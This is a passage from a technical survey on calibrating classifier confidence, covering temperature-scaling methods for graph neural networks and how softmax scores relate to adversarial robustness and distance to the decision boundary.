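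Now take a node for which the GNN outputs a margin t in favour of the first class. Its confidence is σ(t), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the two-class softmax. The real odds that the node belongs to the first class are the ratio of two normal densities, one centred on m and the other on −m. The logarithm of this ratio is

((t + m)² − (t − m)²) / (2s²) = 2mt/s².

With κ = 2m/s², the prediction is therefore correct with probability σ(κt). At every confidence level, the GNN is overconfident if κ < 1 and underconfident if κ > 1. Dividing the margin t by T gives a confidence of σ(t/T), which matches the accuracy exactly when T = 1/κ.

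Suppose r = v = 1, every node has ten neighbours, and homophily drops from 0.9 on the original graph to 0.7 on the new one. On the original graph, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.136. Calibration there requires κ = 1, which fixes a at 2 × 0.8/0.136 = 11.8. The same a then applies to the new graph:

| | Original graph (h = 0.9) | New graph (h = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the averaged feature | 0.8 | 0.4 |
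| Variance of the averaged feature | 0.136 | 0.184 |
| κ | 1 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 82.4% |
| Average confidence | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Best temperature | 1 | 2.7 |

A prediction with confidence 0.90 is now right only 69% of the time. The reverse shift, from homophily 0.7 to 0.9, would give κ = 2.7 and make the GNN underconfident.

If both graphs have the same number of neighbours per node, d cancels and the general formula is

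κ = (2h₂ − 1)(1 + 4h₁(1 − h₁)ρ) / ((2h₁ − 1)(1 + 4h₂(1 − h₂)ρ)),

where h₁ and h₂ are the homophily of the original and new graphs and ρ = r²/v measures how well the features separate the classes. At h₂ = 0.5, κ is zero and the logits carry no information about the class. No temperature can repair that.

Bahi extends the result in several ways. Including the node's own features in the average, as a GCN does, weakens the effect slightly, raising κ to 0.42 in the example. With K classes, the averaged signal vanishes at h = 1/K instead of 1/2. If the features become noisier while homophily stays the same, κ always falls below 1. For example, adding noise that doubles v at h = 0.9 gives κ = 0.58 and a best temperature of 1.7.

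The derivation assumes normally distributed features, many neighbours, and a linear classifier that has the best possible direction and is calibrated on the original graph. It therefore describes how calibration changes between graphs and does not explain the underconfidence that Hsu and colleagues found within a single graph. In simulations that satisfied the main assumptions, the predicted and best temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by 0.11 on average.

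### Trying to correct a new graph without labels

Calculating κ requires the homophily and noise of the new graph, which are unknown when its nodes have no labels. Bahi's method, STAC, instead estimates the accuracy on the new graph and chooses the temperature that makes the average confidence equal to that estimate. Expectation consistency chooses the temperature in the same way, but uses accuracy measured on labelled data.

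STAC computes two estimates and uses the lower one. The first is the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on the original graph. The second is how often predictions stay the same after small random changes to the features and edges. On artificial graphs with noisier features, STAC reduced the ECE from 20.3% to 10.0%, whereas a temperature fitted on the original graph reduced it only to 19.1%.

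On real graphs the method failed. Bahi added noise to the features of five graphs and measured the ECE, in percent, of a logistic regression on averaged features:

| Graph | Homophily | Uncorrected | Temperature from original data | STAC | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
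| minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| questions | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

STAC was worse than no correction on all five. On amazon-ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, so it set the temperature far too low. Averaging over neighbours makes predictions more stable under small changes, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. The problem was the accuracy estimate, since a single temperature fitted to labels from the new data would have made the ECE small (last column).

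A second test on these graphs partly supports the theory. As Bahi added noise, confidence rose relative to accuracy on every graph, which the theory predicted. The paper states that the gap between confidence and accuracy never changed sign, but on roman-empire it went from −7 to +57 percentage points. That model started out underconfident, so the assumption that it was calibrated on the original data did not hold.

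### How graph-specific methods choose a temperature

Most calibration methods designed for GNNs give each node its own temperature. They differ in what information they use and how they compute the temperature from it.

CaGCN, which Wang and co-authors proposed in 2021, trains a second GCN on the outputs of a frozen first one. The second GCN averages these outputs over neighbours and returns a temperature for each node. Training minimises the loss on held-out labelled nodes. The averaging weights depend only on the graph, so a neighbour with very different logits can influence the temperature as much as one with similar logits.

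**GATS**, the method of Hsu and colleagues, builds the five factors into a formula:

Tᵢ = T₀ + (1/H) Σₕ softplus(ω·δcᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ γⱼ τⱼₕ).

The terms work as follows:

- T₀ is a learned constant that corrects general underconfidence.
- τⱼₕ is node j's own contribution. GATS rescales the node's logits to lie between 0 and 1, sorts them by size and takes a learned weighted sum. Sorting means that the result depends on how spread out the logits are and not on which class is on top.
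- αᵢⱼ determines how much node j influences node i. It is larger when their logits are similar, and the weights over node i and its neighbours add up to 1.
- γⱼ has one learned value for training nodes and another for their direct neighbours. For all other nodes it is 1.
- δcᵢ is the relative confidence, and ω is its learned weight.
- softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) turns any number into a positive one. H is the number of versions of τ, normally eight, that GATS averages.

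With seven classes, as on Cora, GATS has only 60 parameters. Hsu and colleagues removed its components one at a time. On Citeseer, removing the sorting raised a GCN's ECE from 4.4% to 5.9%, and removing T₀ raised it to 5.5%. Removing relative confidence made almost no difference.

**GETS** (2025) is a mixture of experts. It trains several GNNs to predict temperatures from different inputs, and a gating network determines how to combine their outputs for each node. It produces a separate scaling factor for each class, so it can change which class is predicted. Tae and colleagues found that it changed at least one test prediction in 98.6% of their experiments.

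**WATS** (2025) describes a node's position with graph wavelets based on the heat kernel, which models how heat placed on one node spreads along the edges. The distribution of heat depends on the immediate neighbourhood at first and on more distant parts of the graph later. WATS uses measurements of this spread at several scales to set the node's softmax temperature, without using the neighbours' logits.

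**HoTS**, which Tae and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the rule

Tᵢ = T_base + β √(2K ln K · (1 − eᵢ)) / (|h̃ᵢ| + 0.02)^α.

Here K is the number of classes and eᵢ is the entropy of the node's scores, scaled to be 1 when the scores are even and 0 when one class has the entire score. The numerator is therefore larger for more confident nodes. The denominator depends on local homophily h, rescaled as h̃ = (Kh − 1)/(K − 1) so that it is 0 when neighbours' classes are random. A small GCN estimates h from the nodes with known labels. This leaves only T_base, β and α to fit.

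For example, two nodes on a graph with seven classes might both have an entropy of 0.5. If the fitted values are T_base = 0.5, β = 0.1 and α = 0.7, the node with an estimated local homophily of 0.9 gets a temperature of 0.90, which raises its confidence. The other, with an estimated homophily of 0.5, gets a temperature of 1.16, which lowers its confidence.

The rule comes from a model similar to Bahi's, except that it treats each node's local homophily as known. In this model, the best temperature is proportional to 1/(1 + d·h̃), or roughly 1/h̃ when there are many neighbours, which corresponds to α = 1. Errors in the estimated homophily weaken this relationship. In simulations, the best α fell from 1.01 with perfect information to 0.18 with the noisiest estimates, which is why HoTS learns α from data.

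### What the comparisons show

ECE figures from different papers are not comparable, even for the same network on the same graph. Hsu and colleagues measured an ECE of 6.5% for a GCN on CoraFull before correction, while Tae and colleagues measured 28.5%. The papers use different numbers of labelled nodes, network sizes and training settings. Huang and colleagues also use 20 bins instead of 15.

These are the GCN results of Hsu and colleagues after correction, again as ECE in percent:

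| Graph | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CaGCN | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.04 | 3.92 | 5.29 | 3.64 |
| Citeseer | 10.66 | 5.15 | 6.86 | 4.43 |
| Pubmed | 7.18 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| CoraFull | 6.50 | 5.54 | 5.86 | 3.76 |
| Computers | 3.00 | 2.65 | 1.72 | 2.23 |
| Photo | 2.24 | 1.68 | 1.99 | 1.51 |
| CS | 1.65 | 0.98 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Physics | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

GATS had the lowest ECE in 14 of the 16 combinations of graph and network, and CaGCN in the other two. But on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, where the GNNs were most underconfident, a single temperature achieved most of the improvement. CaGCN made calibration worse in seven of the 16 cases, and Hsu and colleagues suspect that it is too complex for the task.

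Tae and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 18 datasets, with both GCN and GAT. The mean ECE was 11.43% without correction. HoTS lowered it the most, to 4.79%, compared with 5.37% for a temperature based on entropy, 5.43% for CaGCN, 5.79% for GATS, 6.04% for temperature scaling, 6.32% for GETS and 7.11% for WATS.

Three tiny graphs, Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, account for nearly three quarters of HoTS's lead over temperature scaling. They have between 183 and 251 nodes each, 70% of which are test nodes. With 128 test nodes spread evenly over ten bins and accuracies near 60%, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 11%. HoTS scored between 14% and 16% on the three graphs, so much of that error could be sampling noise. On the other 15 datasets, mean ECE is 2.80% for HoTS, 2.84% for CaGCN, 2.85% for the entropy-based temperature and 3.20% for temperature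 scaling.

Estimated homophily also improved the average very little, even though true local homophily correlated strongly with accuracy. When Tae and colleagues removed it from the formula and kept only the entropy term, the mean ECE was 4.83%, 0.04 points higher. Fixing α at its theoretical value of 1 gave a mean of 5.90%, which was worse than leaving homophily out. HoTS had little effect on decisions, too. When the 30% of nodes with the lowest confidence were discarded, accuracy on the rest was 73.81% with HoTS and 73.73% with temperature scaling.

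*Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (Huang, November 2026) compares HoTS and the other methods on seven of Hsu and colleagues' graphs, using their data splits. It also introduces ISTS, which calculates each node's temperature from 11 simple descriptors, such as its entropy, its distance to the nearest training node and its agreement with neighbours. ISTS has 12 parameters and needs no second network.

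ISTS lowered the NLL by 1.80% on average relative to temperature scaling. A temperature based only on entropy, fitted in the same way, lowered it by 0.68%, so information about the graph accounted for more than half of the gain in this comparison. WATS, the worst method in Tae and colleagues' comparison, lowered the NLL by 1.86%, mostly on Computers and Photo. Huang tried two ways of training WATS and used the better one, so part of the disagreement may come from how well each team trained the method. The ranking also depended on the metric, since GATS ranked first on ECE and ISTS second.

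Huang then tested the design on four more graphs without changing it. On three of them, ISTS had a lower NLL than temperature scaling with both networks. On amazon-ratings, where connected nodes often differ in class, every method's NLL was within 0.7% of temperature scaling's. ISTS ranked first on NLL across the new graphs, but its average rank on ECE was about eighth out of 13.

### One temperature or one per node

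Bahi proves that if κ is the same for every node, using different temperatures gives a higher expected loss than using the best single temperature. Tae and colleagues prove that a correction based on logits alone is not optimal if nodes with the same logits need different temperatures. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the nodes.

Bahi's proof also considers only the information in a node's logit. Suppose homophily is 0.7 throughout the graph and every node has ten neighbours. On average, seven of them share the node's class, but by chance some nodes have nine such neighbours and others five. Bahi's formula treats this variation as noise. Tae and colleagues' model assumes that the number is known for each node, and under that model a node with seven such neighbours needs a temperature 1.8 times as high as a node with nine. Separate temperatures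 can therefore help even when the shift is uniform, if the developer has information about individual nodes that their logits lack.

A developer always knows a node's number of neighbours, d. In Bahi's model, κ is proportional to d if the scale a is the same for every node. Suppose the GNN is calibrated for nodes with ten neighbours. When it gives a confidence of 0.80 to a node with 20 neighbours, its prediction is right 94% of the time, because the average over 20 neighbours is more reliable.

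Separate temperatures can lower the NLL without lowering the ECE, as they did for the daytime and night images in the previous section. Suppose all nodes have a logit margin of 2, and κ is 0.5 for half of them and 1.5 for the rest. A single temperature of 1.2 gives an ECE of zero, but the right temperature for each group lowers the NLL from 0.44 to 0.39. The low ECEs that Bahi achieved on real graphs with one temperature therefore do not show that every node needed the same correction. Those low ECEs also help to explain how ISTS could rank first on NLL but much lower on ECE.

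ISTS offers a practical way to decide, because it penalises differences between temperatures and uses cross-validation on the held-out nodes to find the strongest penalty that does not clearly increase the loss. The resulting temperatures were nearly identical in 28 of 30 runs on Citeseer but differed in 26 of 30 on Computers. Across all seven graphs, they were nearly identical in just over half of the runs. Where they differed, ISTS tended to lower confidence for groups of test nodes that temperature scaling had left overconfident and raise it for those left underconfident (a rank correlation of 0.67 over 246 groups). On the citation graphs, the method needed about 100 labelled calibration nodes before separate temperatures helped.

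Even when nodes are known to need different temperatures, the right ones can be hard to find. In one of Bahi's simulations, a random half of the nodes on the new graph had much noisier features, so no single κ applied. An optional second stage of STAC gave each node its own temperature, based on signals such as agreement with neighbours and stability under small changes. This stage barely improved the separation of correct from incorrect predictions, and a version that used only the logits did about as well.

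## What a softmax score implies about the distance to the decision boundary

In every classifier, the softmax score limits the possible size of the logit margin. The logit margin in turn limits the distance to the decision boundary, but this second limit also depends on how quickly the logits change as the input changes, which can't be determined from the scores.

### From confidence to logit margin

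Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)),

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes and each gap is the distance from that class's logit up to the largest one. The runner-up's gap is the logit margin m, so it contributes e^(−m). Every other class contributes something between 0 and e^(−m). Therefore

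1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) ≤ confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The confidence is at the lower limit when all the other classes tie for second place, and close to the upper limit when every class below the runner-up has negligible probability. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, the gap m between the top two is 2, so the confidence must lie between 0.787 and 0.881. Its actual value is 0.844.

Solving for m shows that a confidence of c implies a logit margin of at least ln(c/(1 − c)) and at most ln(K − 1) more than that. With three classes, for example, a confidence of 0.844 implies a logit margin between 1.69 and 2.38. The two limits are equal when there are two classes and 6.9 apart when there are 1,000. With 1,000 classes, an input with a confidence of 0.5 could be exactly on the boundary, if a second class also has 0.5, or have a logit margin of 6.9, if the other 999 classes share the remaining probability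 equally.

Knowing the second-largest score removes the ambiguity, because m is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the top two scores. In the running example, the ratio is 0.844/0.114 = 7.4, so m is 2.

### Distance in a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes the logit of class k as wₖ·x + bₖ, where wₖ is a vector of weights and bₖ is a constant. The lead of the predicted class i over class j is then a linear function of the input with slope wᵢ − wⱼ. A change of l2 length r can reduce this lead by at most r‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, and it achieves this when it points directly against wᵢ − wⱼ. The distance to a tie with class j is therefore

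(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

and the input margin is the smallest of these distances over all the other classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give this formula along with one for l-infinity distance, which divides by the sum of the absolute weight differences instead. (Neither applies to edge changes in a graph.)

The closest decision boundary can be with a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1, and the first class's weight vector is 10 away from the second's and 20 away from the third's. A tie with the second class is 2/10 = 0.2 away, but a tie with the third is only 3/20 = 0.15 away, so an attacker would do best to aim for the third class, even though it has the lowest score.

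The last layer of a deep network is also a linear classifier, acting on the features that the earlier layers compute, so the same formula gives the exact distance to the boundary in feature space. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that the logit margin is proportional to this distance if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. But the earlier layers can stretch or shrink distances, so a large distance in feature space may correspond to a tiny change in the image.

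### Networks with a bounded slope

A limit on this stretching gives a guaranteed minimum for the input margin. A network's logit vector is L-Lipschitz in l2 if moving the input a distance r never moves the vector of logits by more than Lr. Suppose a change to the input flips the prediction from class i to class j. The fall in logit i and the rise in logit j must add up to at least m. For a given total, the logit vector moves least when the two logits share the change equally, and it then moves √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. The input must therefore have moved by at least

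m / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this bound to certify networks in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) notes that limiting the two logits separately would give a factor of 2 instead of √2, and that √2 is the best possible. In the running example, the nearest tie to (4, 2, 1) is (3, 3, 1), at a distance of 1.41. If L is 10, no change to the input smaller than 0.141 can flip the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for other distances. For l-infinity, the guaranteed distance is m/(2L), where L now limits the change in any single logit relative to the largest change in any pixel value.

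The bound gives only a minimum distance to the boundary, because the logits may change much more slowly than L allows. It therefore cannot rank inputs by distance. As Ngnawé and colleagues explain, an input with a small logit margin can be further from the boundary than one with a large logit margin. They nevertheless measured a strong correlation between logit margin and distance from the boundary in most of the adversarially trained networks they tested.

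The guaranteed distance is often far below the real one. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so the usual method multiplies upper limits for the individual layers, which assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much this and other approximations reduced the guarantee for a small network trained in the ordinary way. Multiplying the layers' limits, instead of using the network's estimated global slope, made the guaranteed distance about 40 times smaller. Using one slope for the whole input space, instead of the slope near each input, reduced it by another factor of 1.13. The remaining gap to the smallest successful attack was a factor of 1.82. Altogether, the guaranteed distance was about 80 times smaller than the change that the attack needed.

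Developers can avoid most of this loss by building networks from layers with a known small L and training them to produce large logit margins. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, this raised certified robust accuracy at an l2 distance of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly after any change up to that distance.

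Kalita and Singh avoid L by giving up protection against worst-case changes, including those an attacker designs. They apply six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, to a set of unlabelled images and record how far the logits move. They multiply each image's largest movement by √2 and choose a threshold that only, say, 5% of these values exceed. A new image is certified if its logit margin is above the threshold. The chance that an image is certified and one of the six changes still alters its predicted class is then at most about 5%, provided that new images resemble the earlier ones.

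### DeepFool's estimate

An attack can approach the input margin from the other side. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear around the current input, so the slope of each lead takes the place of wᵢ − wⱼ. For class j, the estimated distance is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖gradient of (zᵢ − zⱼ)‖.

The algorithm picks the class with the smallest estimated distance, moves the input that far towards that class, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the predicted class changes.

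A two-class classifier with a single input x and a lead of x² − 1 has a boundary at x = 1. At x = 3, the lead is 8 and the slope is 6, so the first estimate of the distance is 8/6 ≈ 1.33, although the true distance is 2. The next two steps are 0.53 and 0.13, which bring the total to 1.99. Such steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool then multiplies the total change by 1.02.

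The first estimate can be too low, as here, or too high if the slope gets steeper closer to the boundary. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the changes it found had an average l2 length of only 0.19% of the image's. For the single-step fast gradient sign method, the average was 4.7%.

### Why confidence alone cannot fix the distance

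No formula can turn confidence alone into a distance to the decision boundary, because temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence without changing its predictions. The same changes to an input flip the prediction of both the original and the rescaled classifier. The smallest such change is therefore the same for both, whichever distance is used.

If one logit is strictly the largest, the confidence falls smoothly from 1 towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes, as the temperature T rises from zero to infinity. Changing T can therefore give an input any confidence between these limits without changing its distance from the decision boundary.

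The earlier formulas agree with this proof. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the logits by T divides both m and L by T, so the guaranteed distance m/(√2 L) stays the same. DeepFool's estimate does not change either, because the lead and its slope shrink by the same factor.

Confidence determines the distance to the boundary if the logit difference changes with distance at a known, constant rate. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, two-class networks whose score near the boundary changes by exactly one unit for each unit of l2 distance. If that score is used as the difference between the two logits, an input with confidence 0.9 is 2.2 units from the boundary. If the logits are then divided by a temperature of T = 2, the same confidence would mean a distance of 4.4.

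### A calibrated classifier that is easy to attack

Calibration does not determine the distance to the decision boundary either. A calibrated classifier can be very easy to attack, or impossible to attack, like the constant model from the first section.

Suppose that two classes are equally common and each input has 10,000 coordinates. In the first class every coordinate has a mean of 0.02, and in the second a mean of −0.02. Each coordinate also has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing the two normal densities shows that the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first class is

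2 × 0.02 × S = 0.04S,

where S is the sum of the coordinates. A classifier that uses 0.04S as the difference between its two logits outputs the true probability of each class given the input, so it is exactly calibrated. It is also the Bayes classifier, meaning that no other classifier is more accurate.

For inputs from the first class, S has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. The classifier is right when S is positive, which happens 97.7% of the time. At the class mean, the logit margin is 0.04 × 200 = 8 and the confidence is 0.9997. But subtracting 0.02 from every coordinate of the class mean reduces S to zero and puts the input on the boundary. Each coordinate changes by only one fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation. The whole change has an l2 length of 2, whereas a typical input is about 100 away from its class mean.

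In this classifier, the l-infinity distance to the boundary is the logit margin divided by 400, so confidence ranks inputs by distance. However, an input classified with confidence 0.99 is only 0.011 from the boundary. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.02 reduces accuracy from 97.7% to 50%, and one who can change each by up to 0.04 reduces it to 2.3%.

The distance also depends on the number of coordinates, even when nothing about the scores does. Keeping the l2 distance between the class means the same gives:

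| Coordinates | Mean of each coordinate | Accuracy | Confidence at a class mean | l-infinity distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±1 | 97.7% | 0.9997 | 1 |
| 100 | ±0.2 | 97.7% | 0.9997 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | 97.7% | 0.9997 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.002 | 97.7% | 0.9997 | 0.002 |

All four classifiers are exactly calibrated, and confidence has the same distribution in each. Someone who saw only their scores and the true labels could not tell them apart.

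Better training would not remove the weakness. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that when two such classes are equally common, the Bayes classifier also has the highest possible accuracy under l2 attacks, as long as the attacker's limit is smaller than the distance from a class mean to the midpoint. An attack of length 1 has the same effect as moving each class mean 1 unit closer to the boundary, which lowers the accuracy here to 84.1%, the most any classifier can achieve under that attack.

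When one class is more common, accurate probabilities and robustness can conflict. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with a single coordinate x, class means of 1 and −1, and a first class that makes up 20% of inputs. The Bayes classifier chooses the first class when x exceeds 0.69. Against an attacker who can move x by 0.5, the best threshold is 1.39. Raising the threshold lowers ordinary accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% but raises accuracy under attack from 79.2% to 81.4%. When x is between the two thresholds, the more robust classifier chooses the second class even though the first is more probable.

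Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) uses a similar model, but with class means much further apart. In that model, one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that withstands l-infinity attacks takes significantly more.

### A robust classifier with badly scaled scores

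At a class mean, the four-coordinate classifier in the table keeps the same prediction under any change smaller than 1 per coordinate. A temperature of 20 would not alter this, but it would lower the classifier's confidence at the mean from 0.9997 to 0.60. The classifier would then be severely underconfident, because it would still be right 97.7% of the time.

Chiron and colleagues found the same combination in trained networks. They limited L during training and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 without correcting the scores. The last column gives the accuracy, in percent, under a standard set of attacks with an l2 limit of 0.5:

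| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Direction of error | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, L not limited | 93.0 | 4.7 | Overconfident | 0.3 |
| Focal loss, L not limited | 93.1 | 1.7 | Overconfident | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training, L not limited | 87.0 | 7.7 | Overconfident | 61.9 |
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 23.0 | Underconfident | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 13.5 | Underconfident | 51.8 |
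| L = 32 | 86.7 | 1.6 | Overconfident | 41.9 |

The network trained with focal loss was well calibrated but almost always failed under attack. The network with L = 4 kept about two thirds of its accuracy, although its ECE was eight times higher.

The Lipschitz bound explains the underconfidence, because it limits the logit margin of an input at distance r from the boundary to √2 Lr. With L = 1 and r = 0.5, the margin is at most 0.71, so the confidence cannot exceed 0.67 even if the network is always right about such inputs. Multiplying this network's logits by about 1.85 after training gave the lowest ECE, without changing any input margin.

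Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, adjusts L during training. After each pass through the data, it fits a temperature on held-out images and divides L by it, which lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, L settled near 35 on CIFAR-10. The resulting network had an ECE of 0.8% and an accuracy under attack of 43.3%. A training loss that demands larger logit margins raised the accuracy under attack to 53.0%, with an ECE of 1.2%, but lowered the ordinary accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9%. Both networks were thus well calibrated, but they differed considerably in robustness.

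### High confidence far from all data

High confidence can also occur where a network has no evidence. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and the logits are linear functions of the input within each region.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing number α. The path αx is straight and the network's linear regions are convex, so the path cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit is a constant plus α times a fixed slope. The logit with the largest slope exceeds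 the others by a growing amount, so the confidence in its class approaches 1. The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region.

Raising the temperature only delays the rise in confidence as an input moves away from the training data. If a two-class network has a logit margin of 2x at input x, its confidence is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. With T = 2, confidence reaches 0.99995 at x = 10. The input may be getting further from the decision boundary as x grows, but it is also getting further from every training example, so the growing margin is not evidence that the prediction is right.

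Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. The scaled images generally had pixel values outside the allowed range, and the theorem does not apply directly to real images, whose values stay within it. But after the researchers moved the values back into that range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

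Confidence far from the training data depends on the architecture. A radial basis function network computes its logits from the input's closeness to each training example, which fades to zero with distance. Far from the data, all the logits therefore approach zero and the scores approach 1/K. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues added a training penalty for high confidence on noise images and on the worst-case images near them. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence on these worst-case images from 1.00 to 0.11 without raising the test error. Scaling an input still eventually produced 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose to 45.

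*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites this work for the claim that an input's distance from the decision boundary is proportional to its largest logit. The theorem does not imply this, and it cannot be true in general. An input with logits 4, 4 and 1 is exactly on the boundary, although its largest logit is 4. Adding 100 to every logit also changes the largest one without affecting any score or prediction.

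### Vote shares under noise

A different kind of score does guarantee a distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the original one chooses most often. If the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no change with an l2 length below

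(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof is based on the original classifier that would be easiest to attack, given these shares. With two classes, this classifier is linear, and its boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. If the share is 0.9, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the input. As long as the input moves less than that, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the original side. Every other classifier with the same shares does at least as well, so the guarantee holds whatever the value of L. It is also the largest guarantee possible from the shares alone.

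Softmax scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would not guarantee any distance to the decision boundary, because they describe the output at a single point, whereas a vote share depends on the predictions throughout the surrounding region. Changing the softmax temperature does not affect the vote share, since the original classifier's predictions stay the same. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, noise with standard deviation 0.5 would give the top class a vote share of 0.99997 at a class mean, which certifies an l2 distance of exactly 2. The softmax confidence was 0.9997 for any number of coordinates, so it did not indicate how small a change to each coordinate would be enough to change the prediction.

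A vote share of 0.9 does not mean that the prediction is right 90% of the time. Brau and colleagues stress that this kind of certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can be certified too.

Sampling also limits the guarantee. The class shares of a neural network can't be computed exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from noisy copies of the image and use a lower confidence limit for p_A. If all of 1,000 copies get the same class, the true share is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the certified distance is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies did, the distance would rise only to 1.91. More noise certifies larger distances but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a smoothed network with σ = 0.25 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and was certifiably right on 49% of images at a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, its ordinary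 accuracy was 44%, and it was certifiably right on 12% at a distance of 3.

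## Experiments on whether easily attacked inputs have unreliable scores

Calibration and input margins can vary independently from one classifier to another, but within a single trained network, the inputs that are easiest to attack might still have the least reliable scores. Qin, Wang and colleagues tested this on three ordinary image classifiers in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020).

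### Sorting images by attack distance

Qin and colleagues attacked every test image with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest l2 change that alters the predicted class. They sorted the images by the size of the change it found, split them into ten equal groups and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. The networks were a ResNet-29 for CIFAR-10 (91.4% accurate), a wide ResNet for CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet (77.7%).

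Accuracy and confidence both rose with attack distance, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The easily attacked groups were generally the most overconfident, while the hardest to attack had an ECE close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set may have reduced overfitting. They also found that the scores of easily attacked images varied more when they trained the same network several times.

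Sampling noise probably exaggerates the differences in ECE. Each CIFAR group has only 1,000 images. If these fell into ten bins of 100, perfectly calibrated predictions would still have an average ECE of about 0.04 at an accuracy of 60%, but less than 0.01 at 99%. Noise can't explain the whole pattern, though, since average confidence also exceeded accuracy by more in the easily attacked groups.

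### What uniform overconfidence would look like

A more serious difficulty is that the same pattern would appear if the network's logits were simply too large everywhere. Suppose that a two-class network has logits twice as large as they should be, so that a temperature of 2 would calibrate it perfectly:

| Logit margin | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
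| 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

If inputs with larger logit margins also tend to be further from the decision boundary, sorting inputs by attack distance will put most of the overconfidence in the easily attacked groups. In that case, attack distance adds no information beyond the logit margin, and fitting one temperature would eliminate the correlation between attack distance and overconfidence.

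The first row might also explain the ImageNet exception. For an input exactly on the boundary, the network has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so it isn't overconfident. If a tenth of the ImageNet images were close to a tie, the most easily attacked group would look well calibrated even though the network's logits were too large.

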